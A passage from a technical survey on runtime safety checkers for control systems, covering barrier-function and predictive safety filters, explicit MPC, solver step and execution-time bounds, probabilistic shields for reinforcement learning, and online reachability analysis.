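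The problem has no solution when the barrier conditions and the actuator limits conflict. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) shows how to compute in advance where all the constraints are compatible. Another common remedy is to add a slack variable, which lets the solver violate a constraint in exchange for a large penalty. The problem then always has a solution, but an action with non-zero slack violates the barrier condition, so a default-deny checker must still reject it.

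### Searching for a plan that ends somewhere safe

A barrier filter needs a barrier function, which may be hard to find. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that needs only a small safe set, called the terminal set, and searches for a way to reach it. At each step, this predictive safety filter chooses a sequence of N inputs. The first input should be as close as possible to the proposed action, every predicted state must be acceptable, and the last predicted state must lie in the terminal set. For the car, the terminal set could consist of the states in which it has stopped short of the obstacle. The car carries out only the first input, and the filter plans again in the next period.

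Suppose the filter has found such a plan and the car has carried out its first input. The other N − 1 inputs still lead to a standstill, and the filter can add one that keeps the brakes on, which gives a full plan of N inputs for the new state. So if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, a property known as recursive feasibility. The terminal set in Wabersich and Zeilinger's design is more general, and the system may leave it as long as it remains safe, so there may be no extra input that completes the plan. When the full problem has no solution, the filter plans N − 1 steps ahead, then N − 2, and so on until the system reaches the terminal set.

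Without a terminal set, the argument fails. Suppose the filter plans one second ahead and requires only that the car not hit anything during that second. Full braking from 20 m/s covers 17.5 m in one second, so the filter lets the car hold its speed until the obstacle is about 17.5 m away. The car then brakes fully, but a tenth of a second later no one-second plan avoids the obstacle, and the car hits it at about 15 m/s.

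A small terminal set requires a long plan. To hold 20 m/s for one more step of 0.1 s and then stop, the car needs a 41-step plan. If engineers compute the full safe set d ≥ v²/(2b) in advance and use it as the terminal set, a one-step plan is enough. Computing the set before deployment therefore makes the optimisation problem at run time smaller.

The argument also assumes that the car ends up exactly where the model predicts. To allow for model errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints more at later steps of the plan. They tested this in a simulation where a controller had to learn to swing up a pendulum without letting it go more than 5 degrees past the top. The tightening rose from 2 per cent after one step to 38 per cent at the end of the 20-step plan. The controller learned the task in eight attempts without breaking a constraint, but they had chosen the amount of tightening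 by simulation and had not proved that it was enough.

If the errors are larger than expected, the problem may have no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second problem with slack, which always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works, but does not guarantee that the system stays safe in the meantime.

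### Solving the problem for every state in advance

Model predictive control also plans N steps ahead and carries out only the first, but it optimises performance. In 2002, Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos showed that engineers can solve the planning problem for all states before deployment when the system and constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic. This is called explicit model predictive control.

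A one-dimensional case can be solved by hand. A trolley is x metres from its target and can move at most 1 m per period. Planning one step ahead, it chooses the move u that minimises u² + (x + u)². Without the limit, the best move is u = −x/2, which is allowed if x is between −2 and 2. Beyond that, the trolley moves 1 m towards the target. The complete solution has three regions:

- if x < −2, u = 1
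- if −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, u = −x/2
- if x > 2, u = −1.

A two-step plan has five regions. Within 5/3 m of the target, neither move reaches its limit, and the first move is −0.6x. Between 5/3 m and 3 m on either side, only the first move is at its limit, and beyond 3 m both are. Each further step adds two regions.

The general method works the same way. A constraint is active if it holds with equality at the solution. Once the active constraints are known, solving a system of linear equations gives the solution as an affine function of the state (a linear function plus a constant). This function remains valid as long as the other constraints hold and no active constraint should be dropped. These conditions are linear inequalities in the state, so the region where each function is valid is a polyhedron. With m constraints there are 2ᵐ possible sets of active constraints, though many never occur.

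Schaller, Arnström and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers*, generated such solutions for four small problems and compared them on a laptop with OSQP, a popular iterative solver:

| Problem | Constraints | Possible active sets | Regions | Average lookup | Average with OSQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | 7 | 128 | 5 | 0.1 µs | 54 µs |
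| Regression | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.4 µs | 126 µs |
| Predictive control, 5 steps | 10 | 1,024 | 63 | 1 µs | 790 µs |
| Share portfolio | 7 | 128 | 127 | 0.5 µs | 7 µs |

These times are averages, but the maximum number of operations is known in advance. The software stores the regions in a search tree, and *Parallel Explicit Model Predictive Control* (2019) notes that the lookup time then grows only with the logarithm of the number of regions. Finding one of 465 regions means searching about nine levels of a balanced tree. The lookup involves no division, so it can't fail by dividing by zero.

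Memory is the limiting factor, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, and each step of the plan adds constraints. A safety filter also needs regions with more dimensions, because its solution depends on the proposed action as well as the state. For a machine with six state variables and two inputs, the regions have eight dimensions. One way to save memory is to split the problem into small ones with precomputed solutions and coordinate them during operation. In an example from *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019), this took 465 regions and 36 kB regardless of the plan's length, but each decision required several rounds of lookups.

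### Explicit barrier filters

The constraints of a barrier filter are usually nonlinear in the state, so its regions can have curved boundaries. Mestres and colleagues therefore do not store the regions. Their filter uses the active constraints from the previous period to compute an action from a formula, then tests whether that action is optimal. If it is not, the filter searches for the right set of active constraints.

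In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw control, the filter had to search for only 8 of 3,000 samples. This saves a lot of computing time on average, but the deadline has to allow for the samples that need a search. With two inputs and eight constraints, at most two constraints normally determine the solution, so a search tests at most 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 sets of constraints, and its time is easy to bound. The number of sets grows quickly with more inputs and constraints, and in Mestres and colleagues' timing tests OSQP was faster when there were many constraints and few inputs.

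For some linear systems, the filter can find the exact solution without a search. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* identifies objectives for which the filter only has to limit each component of the action separately, in suitable coordinates.

### How many steps does a solver need?

If the problem is too large to solve in advance, the filter has to run an iterative solver. This works well in practice. Schaller and colleagues note that solvers generated by the program CVXGEN guide the landings of SpaceX's first stages. But guaranteeing a deadline requires a bound on the number of steps the solver needs. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, call it cheating to simply stop the solver after a set number of steps, because its answer may not be good enough.

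For gradient methods, the bound depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to its smallest. In ordinary gradient descent, the largest curvature limits the step size, so progress is slow in the direction of smallest curvature, where each step multiplies the error by 1 − 1/κ. With κ = 100, this factor is 0.99, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes 688 steps.

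The fast gradient method adds momentum. Before each step, it moves on from the current point by a fraction β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) of its last movement. The error e in the slowest direction then follows

e_{k+1} = (1 − 1/κ)[(1 + β)e_k − βe_{k−1}].

For κ = 100, β is 9/11 and the equation becomes e_{k+1} = 1.8e_k − 0.81e_{k−1}. If the error shrinks by a constant factor z at each step, then z² = 1.8z − 0.81, or (z − 0.9)² = 0, so z is 0.9, which equals 1 − 1/√κ. Since 0.9⁶⁶ is just under 0.001, a thousandfold reduction takes about 66 steps. The rigorous bound on the excess cost shrinks at the same rate but may start up to twice as high, which could add seven steps.

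The same bound holds when the only constraints are upper and lower limits on each input, because the solver can clip the inputs after every step. In linear predictive control, κ is the same for every state, so engineers can calculate it before deployment. If the curvature changes during operation, they need a bound on κ that covers every case.

Wu and colleagues avoid this dependence with an interior-point method, which solves a system of linear equations in every step. For n constraints and a tolerance ε, their solver always takes exactly

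⌈log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1))⌉

steps. With ε = 10⁻⁶, this gives 108 steps for 8 constraints and 436 for 99. By the end, the solver has either found an approximate solution or detected that none exists. The second result matters for a safety filter, because it can hand over to the fallback controller at once. In tests with 100 random unsolvable problems at each level of difficulty, Wu and colleagues' solver recognised all of them, while OSQP missed some even with up to 500,000 steps.

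For a car-following filter on a desktop computer, the solver took 0.065 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.008 ms. Wu and colleagues treat 0.075 ms as a certified limit, but the formula fixes only the number of solver steps, and a limit in milliseconds still requires a worst-case execution time (WCET). They also used the solver for predictive control of an F-16 with a 50 ms period. Planning 20 steps ahead took 47.6 ms, and planning 25 steps ahead took 86.3 ms. They recommended planning 10 steps ahead, which took 8.7 ms, because the approximate solutions slightly violated the constraints at 15 steps or more.

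### Finding the exact worst case of an active-set solver

An active-set solver guesses which constraints are active, solves the resulting linear equations, and adds or removes a constraint if the result is not optimal. In theory, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but in practice it is usually far smaller. In 2017, Cimini and Bemporad showed how to find the exact maximum number of steps for a particular control problem.

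In the trolley example, suppose the solver starts by assuming that no constraint is active, which gives u = −x/2. If x is between −2 and 2, the solver finishes after one step. Otherwise the move is too large, so the solver adds the violated limit and finishes after the second step. The worst case over all states is therefore two steps.

For a larger problem, a program follows the solver for all states at once. Wherever two states in a region would lead the solver to make different choices, the program splits the region. When it finishes, the solver takes the same sequence of steps for every state in a region, and the longest sequence is the worst case. *A Unifying Complexity Certification Framework for Active-Set Methods for Convex Quadratic Programming* (Arnström and Axehill, 2020) extended the analysis to a whole family of solvers. For an F-16 control problem, the analysis found worst cases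 of 21 and 24 steps for two solvers, while random sampling for the same length of time found at most 14 and 15. Arnström and Axehill confirmed the higher numbers by running the solvers on states from the worst regions.

A suitably written solver executes the same instructions for every state in a region, so timing it on one state per region can give an exact running time. In *Exact Worst-Case Execution-Time Analysis for Implicit Model Predictive Control*, Arnström, Broman and Axehill (2023) did this for a pendulum on a cart, using a simple microcontroller that started each run from the same hardware state. The worst case was 136,809 processor cycles. The static analyser aiT, which lacked information about which sequences of steps were possible, gave a bound about 40 times as high.

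The number of regions still grows quickly, from 2,003 for a six-step plan to 1,543,888 for 14 steps. But the microcontroller never has to store the regions, because they are needed only for the analysis, which took under three hours for the 14-step plan. Certification can therefore handle larger problems than a lookup table can.

The analysis usually assumes exact arithmetic. *Lift, Partition, and Project* (2022) warns that rounding errors can make the solver take more steps than certified. In the worst case, it cycles through the same active sets forever.

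### What may a solver return if it stops early?

When a filter runs out of time, a suboptimal action is acceptable only if it is feasible. Suppose the car's filter is looking for the acceleration closest to zero that is no higher than −2.5 m/s². Returning −4 m/s² would make the car brake harder than necessary but satisfy the barrier condition, while returning −2 m/s² would be closer to the proposed action but violate the condition.

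Ogri and colleagues include early stopping in their proof. Their filter may return any action that meets the tightened barrier condition. If the action's cost, half its squared distance from the intended action, is within ε of the minimum, the action is at most √(2ε) from the optimal one. The tolerance ε affects how much the filter interferes but not safety.

Not every solver can stop in this way. A primal active-set solver starts from a feasible action and keeps every later action feasible. A dual active-set solver generally satisfies all the constraints only when it finishes, and many other solvers approach the permitted region from outside. The filter should therefore test the returned action against the original constraints, which takes a few multiplications per constraint. If the solver works to a known accuracy, engineers can also tighten the constraints by that amount in advance.

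If the model is accurate, a predictive filter already has a feasible solution, which is the rest of its previous plan with the extra input added at the end. A solver that starts there and accepts only feasible improvements has a safe plan before its first step, so safety doesn't require a bound on the number of steps. The solver's speed determines how close the action comes to the proposed one.

### Problems that are not convex

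Schoellig and colleagues explain that the predictive filter solves a quadratic program if the system is linear, but a non-convex problem if it is nonlinear. A barrier filter evaluates the nonlinear functions only at the current state. A predictive filter must also solve for the future states, each of which depends nonlinearly on the one before. Safe plans may also fall into separate groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, with no safe plan between them.

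No useful bound on the number of steps is known for such problems in general. A solver may settle on a plan that is only locally the best, or fail to find a safe plan even when one exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger solved their pendulum problem in real time with the general-purpose solver IPOPT, but this shows only that the solver was fast enough in those runs.

A filter can limit its computation by replacing the nonlinear model with a linear approximation around the previous plan and solving a fixed number of quadratic programs. The step bounds for convex problems then apply to each program. But the resulting plan is safe only for the approximation, so the filter still has to simulate it with the nonlinear model and check every state, allowing for model errors. For a plan of N steps, this takes N evaluations of the model, which is easy to bound. If the plan fails the check, the filter can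 keep following the previous one.

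## For random environments, should shields be computed in advance or during operation?

A warehouse robot at a crossing has only a few corridors to choose from, so its checker can examine every option without an optimisation solver. The hard part is working out how risky each option is, because the robot can't know which way the forklifts around it will turn.

The usual model of a random environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state for each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Many policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The shields described here rely on sensors to identify the current state correctly.

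### Ruling out every possible violation

Shields began in hardware design, as a way to enforce a few critical rules on circuits too complex to verify. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of traffic lights where a highway meets a farm road. The lights must never be green for both roads, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield has to correct a bad output at once, without knowing the next input. For these two rules, the shield is two logical formulas. The highway gets a green light if the controller asks for one and no emergency vehicle is coming. The farm road gets one under the same conditions, unless the controller has also asked for green on the highway.

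Other rules require planning ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100 before the valve is allowed to close again, so the shield blocks opening above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres.

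A program finds such limits by solving a game against a worst-case environment, as it does for a shield with delayed observation. It starts with all states that break no rule. It then removes every state in which each available action might lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states form the winning region, the discrete counterpart of the largest safe set. The shield permits exactly those actions that are certain to lead to a state in this region. The game for the tank has 602 states.

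### Limiting the probability of a violation

A game-based shield blocks an action even if the chance that it leads to a violation is one in a million. In many random environments, it therefore blocks every action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) instead computes the lowest achievable risk of each action, which is the probability of a violation if the policy makes the safest choice at every later step.

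Suppose a robot is in an aisle and has to reach its dock. It can take a detour, or a shortcut that usually leads through a junction. The model has four states: aisle, junction, dock and crash.

| State | Action | Reaches dock | Reaches junction | Crashes at once | Lowest achievable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle | Detour | 98% | – | 2% | 2% |
| Aisle | Shortcut | 16% | 80% | 4% | 8% |
| Junction | Go slowly | 95% | – | 5% | 5% |
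| Junction | Go fast | 90% | – | 10% | 10% |

The program works backwards. The safest action at the junction has a 5% risk, so the shortcut has a risk of 4% + 80% × 5% = 8%.

An absolute threshold of 10 per cent permits all four actions. A threshold of 4 per cent blocks the shortcut, but it also blocks both actions at the junction, so a robot that starts there would have no permitted action. A shield with an absolute threshold therefore needs an exception that always permits the safest action.

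Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1. An action passes if δ times its risk is no higher than the lowest risk in that state. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield then blocks the shortcut, which is four times as risky as the detour, but lets the robot go fast at the junction. The safest action always passes. However, if a state has an action with no risk, the rule blocks every action with any risk unless δ is zero.

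They tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, with ghosts whose behaviour the program had learned from observation. The model for the classic maze has roughly 10¹² states, even without recording which dots Pac-Man has eaten. They made the computation manageable by treating each state separately, looking only ten steps ahead, and calculating the risk from each ghost on its own. The largest maze, with four ghosts, required about 270,000 calculations, which took five and a half hours on one processor core.

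### Computing the shield between decisions

Each of those calculations concerns one state and the next few steps, so a program could also do it during operation, and only for states the system is about to reach. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea for systems that have some time between decisions.

One example is a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake collects apples and must not run into the other. A snake can change direction only at crossings. While it travels along a corridor, the shield works out every state the game could be in when the snake reaches the next crossing. These states differ only in what the opponent may have done by then. For each corridor that leads on from the crossing, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within a set number of further steps. If the opponent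 makes a choice before the snake arrives and there is time left, the shield repeats the calculation with fewer possible states.

Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 such calculations for each setting on a laptop:

| Steps ahead | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 s in every case |
| 20 | Under 1 s on average, about 3 s at worst |
| Close to 30 | Over 10 s on average, minutes at worst |

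These are measured times, with no proved upper bound. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where the system can wait for a late result. A warehouse robot, unlike a car at speed, can stop at the crossing and wait.

With a 15-step lookahead, a simple learning program never lost a game to a collision during training. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield on, while a program trained and run without a shield won 54. But removing the shield after training hurt performance. In a harder version of the game, a neural network trained with a shield won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield on and 698 with it off. A network trained and run without a shield won 870, because it had learned from its own collisions.

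### What does a lookahead cost?

Suppose an MDP has a million states, with five actions in each state. A table listing the risk of every action in every state has five million entries. At 4 bytes per entry, it takes up 20 MB, and the checker reads the risk of a proposed action in a single step. A table that records only whether each action passes needs one bit per entry, or 625 kB, but engineers have to rebuild it whenever they change the risk threshold.

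A lookahead without a table must follow every action and every outcome, which multiplies the number of branches by 15 at each step. There are 15⁴ = 50,625 branches at depth four and 15⁶ = 11,390,625 at depth six. At a microsecond per branch, searching to depth four takes about 0.05 s and searching to depth six takes about 11 s. A computer ten times as fast could not search one step deeper in the same time.

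Updating every state in the table once takes 15 million calculations and extends the horizon by one step. Computing the six-step risk of all million states therefore takes six updates, or 90 million calculations, about as many as eight lookaheads of depth six.

A lookahead needs far less computation if it merges branches that reach the same state after the same number of steps, because the remaining risk is the same for all of them. Suppose the robot moves on a grid, and every outcome either leaves it where it is or takes it to one of the four adjacent squares. After six steps, it can be on any of at most 85 squares. The search has to continue from 146 combinations of square and step number, with 15 calculations for each, so it needs 2,190 calculations instead of 11 million.

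Other moving objects reduce this saving. With one forklift that moves in the same way, there are 85² = 7,225 possible combinations of positions after six steps, and with three forklifts there are 52 million. Merging also helps less when the state records part of the system's past. In Snake, two routes to the same crossing can leave the snake's body in different corridors, so they lead to different states. Könighofer and colleagues' bound on the number of states grows exponentially with the number of decision points within reach, and the computing time also grew exponentially with the horizon.

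A precomputed table is better if the model is small enough to store and doesn't change. Lookahead during operation is better if the system will visit only a small part of a huge state space, or if engineers don't know the map before deployment. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that computing the shield that looks furthest ahead would take days if done in advance, because there are thousands of decision states and each takes over 10 s.

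### Risks beyond the horizon

A shield with a finite horizon, like a predictive filter without a terminal set, can approve an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. For example, a robot whose shield looks five steps ahead may enter a dead end ten squares long while a forklift follows it.

Computing the shield in advance does not solve this if the horizon stays short. In a small maze with one ghost, Jansen and colleagues' shield raised Pac-Man's share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, and with four ghosts Pac-Man never won. They explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded. Treating the ghosts separately may have made this worse. If Pac-Man can escape one ghost only by going left and another only by going right, he is trapped, but each ghost seems harmless when considered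 alone.

An analysis before deployment can remove the horizon by updating the table until the values settle. This is useful for a task that ends, such as reaching the dock. If a system runs indefinitely, a violation is often certain to happen eventually. Jansen and colleagues chose a finite horizon partly for this reason and partly because errors in a learned model add up over time.

Risk estimates that are updated from zero approach the true risk from below, so stopping early gives values that are too low. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) bases its shield on a function β that is never below the lowest achievable risk. β equals 1 in every state that counts as a violation. In every other state, some action must keep β from rising on average (the supermartingale condition). Checking this takes one pass through the table.

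A lookahead can also use such a function to account for risk beyond its horizon. If the search uses β(s) as the remaining risk in each state s where it stops, its result is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk over unlimited time. States in a winning region have β = 0, so they serve the same purpose as the terminal set of a predictive filter.

### Why a threshold on each action is not enough

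If a shield tests each action separately, the risk of the whole run can exceed the shield's threshold, even when the shield uses exact risks over unlimited time. With a threshold of 10%, the robot in the aisle may take the shortcut, whose risk is 8% if the robot goes slowly at the junction. At the junction, it may then go fast, because the risk of doing so is exactly 10%. The total risk is then 4% + 80% × 10% = 12%, which is above the threshold.

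The error can be much larger. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield with such a threshold on a power-management problem where the total risk was supposed to stay below 1 per cent. The shield allowed every action of a policy trained without regard for safety, and the risk remained at 47.9 per cent.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this by carrying a risk budget from one state to the next. If the robot starts with 10 per cent, the shortcut's 4 per cent risk of an immediate crash leaves 6 per cent. The robot reaches the junction in 80 per cent of cases, so its budget there is 6/0.8 = 7.5 per cent. Going fast would exceed this, but the robot may go slowly or toss a coin to choose between the two speeds.

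A limit on total risk also forces the shield to interfere with some acceptable policies. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot left or right, and on each side one action is safe and the other certainly causes a crash. The total risk may be at most 50 per cent, so a policy that takes the dangerous action on only one side is acceptable. But when the robot is on the left, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right. If the shield permits the dangerous action on both sides, a policy that takes it on both is certain to crash. If it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with an acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and leave every acceptable policy alone.

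Engineers therefore have to choose where the shield will allow risk. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of the policy's past choices. They permit a choice if the riskiest policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. Choices added early can use up the allowance for later ones, so the order matters.

The shield can also grow during operation, but only between runs. In the coin example, a shield that updated itself during a run could permit the dangerous action on the left after the robot had gone left, and the one on the right after it had gone right. A shield that permitted only one of these actions in all runs would meet the 50 per cent limit, but permitting whichever one the robot reaches would make a crash certain.

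In a drone model with 87,000 states and a limit of 20 per cent, the shield built from logs permitted 74 per cent of the choices made by a policy that ignored safety, while a shield that allowed no risk permitted 16 per cent. The extra permissiveness requires memory and some computing time, because the shield built from logs used up to about 390 MB and solved a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) for each check. It still averaged 1,600 to 2,300 checks per second across four models, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the simpler shield. Guaranteeing a deadline would require a bound on how long the slowest linear program takes to solve.

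### When the probabilities are uncertain

All these calculations use transition probabilities that engineers often have to estimate from data. Suppose the robot takes the detour 1,000 times without crashing. The simplest estimate of the crash risk is zero, and a shield that used this estimate would treat the detour as harmless.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute an interval for each probability instead. If the model has 1,000 transition probabilities and all the intervals must be right at once with 95 per cent confidence, the detour's risk could be as high as about 1.05 per cent. After 20,000 trips without a crash, this upper bound falls to about 0.05 per cent. The program then computes the shield for the worst probabilities within the intervals. With the same 95 per cent confidence, every policy the shield permits meets the limit on total risk.

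The tests used media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on simple estimates often missed the required safety level when there were few samples. Shields based on intervals met it, although they were very cautious at first, and in one version of Pac-Man the intervals from small samples were too wide to build any shield. Each evaluation used only 15 games, repeated with three random seeds, so the proof is much stronger evidence than the tests. The proof covers probabilities that vary within the intervals. If the forklift drivers adopt a new route that moves the probabilities outside those intervals, the engineers need new data and a new shield.

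### Continuous systems

Engineers can apply the same ideas to a continuous system by dividing its state space into cells, as in the offline proof for the delivery robot. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) does this before deployment, for controllers that take one fixed action in each cell. The aim is to correct the controller itself so that it needs no shield.

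Their program follows the reachable states forward until it finds a possible violation. Blocking the last action before the violation is often too late, as it was for the car 39 m from the obstacle. The program therefore looks for another action after which every possible next cell again has a safe action, and so on up to the time of the violation. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches one step further ahead. When it finds a solution, it changes the controller only in the affected cells and checks the result again.

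This is the same kind of branching search as an online shield's lookahead, but it can take as long as necessary because the controller is not yet in service. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers for adaptive cruise control, docking and driving in this way. A repaired controller is safe from every starting state in the analysis for a fixed number of steps, or indefinitely if the set of reachable states stops growing. A failed search doesn't rule out a safe controller, because the cells and bounds may have been too coarse.

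## What does computing reachable sets during operation add?

A precomputed safe set has to work in every situation the machine may encounter. A checker that runs during operation takes the current state, the road ahead and nearby obstacles as inputs, so it has to prove safety only for that case. Like an online shield, it checks only a short time ahead. But a car can be in infinitely many states, so the checker has to track whole sets of states.

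### Proving one recovery

Computing reachable sets during operation can let the checker accept safe actions that it would otherwise reject, as the cart on its track shows. The cart's fallback sets the acceleration to −y − 2w, and engineers have proved that this keeps the cart within 1 m of the midpoint from any state in the ellipse V ≤ 1. Suppose the untrusted controller proposes an action that would leave the cart 0.6 m right of the midpoint, moving right at 0.9 m/s. V would be about 1.49, so a checker that uses only the ellipse rejects the action. Yet if the fallback took over in that state, the cart would turn round about 0.81 m from the midpoint and enter the ellipse after 0.6 s.

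A checker that can prove this in time may approve the action. The proof covers one recovery, from one predicted state, for 0.6 s. Safety after that is guaranteed only because the recovery ends in a set that engineers proved safe in advance. If the computation reached only 0.5 s ahead, V would still be 1.01 at the end, and the checker would have to reject the action.

### Boxes, zonotopes and the wrapping effect

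The checker doesn't know the predicted state exactly. Suppose the errors are at most 1 cm in position and 1 cm/s in velocity. The simplest set that covers every possibility is a box, with one interval for each variable. With the fallback in control and each command held for 0.1 s, the cart moves according to

y′ = 0.995y + 0.09w and w′ = −0.1y + 0.8w.

The centre of the box follows these equations. In the half-widths r_y and r_w, the worst cases add up, so the minus sign disappears:

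r_y′ = 0.995r_y + 0.09r_w and r_w′ = 0.1r_y + 0.8r_w.

After one step, the box's half-widths are 1.085 cm and 0.9 cm/s. After six steps, they are about 1.4 cm and 0.7 cm/s, and the whole box lies inside the ellipse. The calculation takes fewer than 200 multiplications. The checker must also cover the motion between steps, which adds only millimetres here.

Over longer times, the box becomes far too large:

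| Time | True spread in position | Box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 s | ±1.2 cm | ±1.4 cm |
| 2 s | ±0.6 cm | ±2.3 cm |
| 5 s | ±0.07 cm | ±6.2 cm |

The fallback pulls all the trajectories together, so the true reachable set shrinks, but the box eventually grows by about 3 per cent per step. One step turns the box of states into a slanted parallelogram. The method then draws an upright box around the parallelogram, which adds corners that the cart can't reach, and the next step includes those corners in its calculation. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

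Zonotopes avoid it for linear systems. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) defines a zonotope by a centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, g_p. The zonotope contains every point c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p with each α between −1 and 1. The cart's starting box has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). One step turns them into (0.995, −0.1) and (0.09, 0.8), which describe the slanted parallelogram exactly. A second step gives (0.981, −0.180) and (0.162, 0.631). Adding their first entries gives a spread of 1.143 cm in position, compared with 1.161 cm for the box. After 5 s the zonotope still matches the true set.

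If wind pushes the cart, each step adds at least one generator for the new disturbance. After 50 steps, the zonotope would have at least 52. To limit computing time, the program occasionally replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators, which brings back some of the error.

More precise sets can also make the final test slower. For an ordinary zonotope, the largest possible position is the centre's position plus the sum of the absolute values of the generators' position entries. Constrained zonotopes can represent more shapes, but *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) notes that even testing whether one contains a given point requires solving a linear program. A checker that uses them therefore also needs a bound on the solver's running time.

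Error can also come from sources other than wrapping. A paper by Stanley Bak and Taylor Johnson, reprinted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Formal Modeling, Monitoring, and Control of Emergence in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), considers a point on a line whose controller updates its acceleration 200 times a second. In simulation, the point settled at its target, but the sets computed by two established reachability tools kept growing because the tools added a small error at every controller update.

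### Stopping early with a valid answer

Bak, Johnson and colleagues applied online reachability to Simplex in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2014). Before deployment, they computed an ellipsoid in which the fallback is safe. During operation, the untrusted controller may take the system outside the ellipsoid, as long as the checker proves that the fallback could bring the system back without breaking a constraint on the way.

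The algorithm represents reachable sets as boxes and also works for nonlinear systems. Engineers supply a function that bounds how fast each variable can change anywhere in a given box. The algorithm uses these bounds to work out how far each face of the box could move, advances time for as long as the bounds remain valid, and repeats. Each advance covers at least half the desired time step, which limits the number of steps.

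If time remains after a complete pass, the algorithm starts again with half the step size, which gives tighter bounds but takes about twice as long. If the first pass takes 1 ms, four passes take 15 ms, and a fifth would exceed a 25 ms budget. Every completed pass gives a set that contains all possible trajectories, so the checker can approve the action as soon as one pass proves it safe. But smaller steps do not remove the wrapping effect, so the method suits short recoveries.

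*Real-Time Verification for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) extends the halving scheme to groups of agents, each of which computes its own reachable set. *Anytime Ellipsoidal Over-approximation of Forward Reach Sets of Uncertain Linear Systems* (2021) also trades precision for computing time, but uses ellipsoids instead of boxes.

*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) tests the approach on an inverted pendulum with four state variables and a limited motor. Computing reachable sets during operation made the region in which the untrusted controller could operate 227 per cent larger than with the earlier method. In the paper's simulations, the best possible improvement was 247 per cent. The 2016 journal version, which has the same title, describes the region only as "over twice as large", so 227 per cent may be the new region's size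 relative to the old one. On either reading, the online check achieved most of the possible gain. The researchers also ran the algorithm on ARM processors and small AVR microcontrollers.

Stopping early helps only if the first pass has finished, so a hard deadline requires a bound on that pass's worst-case execution time (WCET). *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* presents a version in which one precision setting limits the number of iterations. The checker could then choose the setting to fit the time left. The smallest WCET bound on an Infineon XMC4500 microprocessor was about 33 ms, slightly longer than Autoware's default step of 30 ms.

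### Adjusting actions for two drones

A filter can use the same kind of proof to change an action slightly instead of rejecting it. Llanes, Abate and Coogan did this in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* for two drones, each moving in a vertical plane, with eight state variables in total. At each control step, their program computes where the drones could end up under a backup controller. It then looks for the action closest to the proposed one that keeps this reachable set within reach of a small region already proved safe. If it finds none, the backup controller takes over.

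The program saves time by computing the box from a single simulation. The simulation follows the box's lower and upper corners together, with the worst disturbance for each, so it has 16 variables instead of eight. The program also searches for the best moment to reach the safe region mainly near the moment it found last time. Computing the reachable set took less than 5 ms and the optimisation less than 1 ms, which allowed 100 updates a second. In a flight experiment, an unsafe controller sent both drones to the same point, and the filter kept them apart.

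### A scale-model racing car

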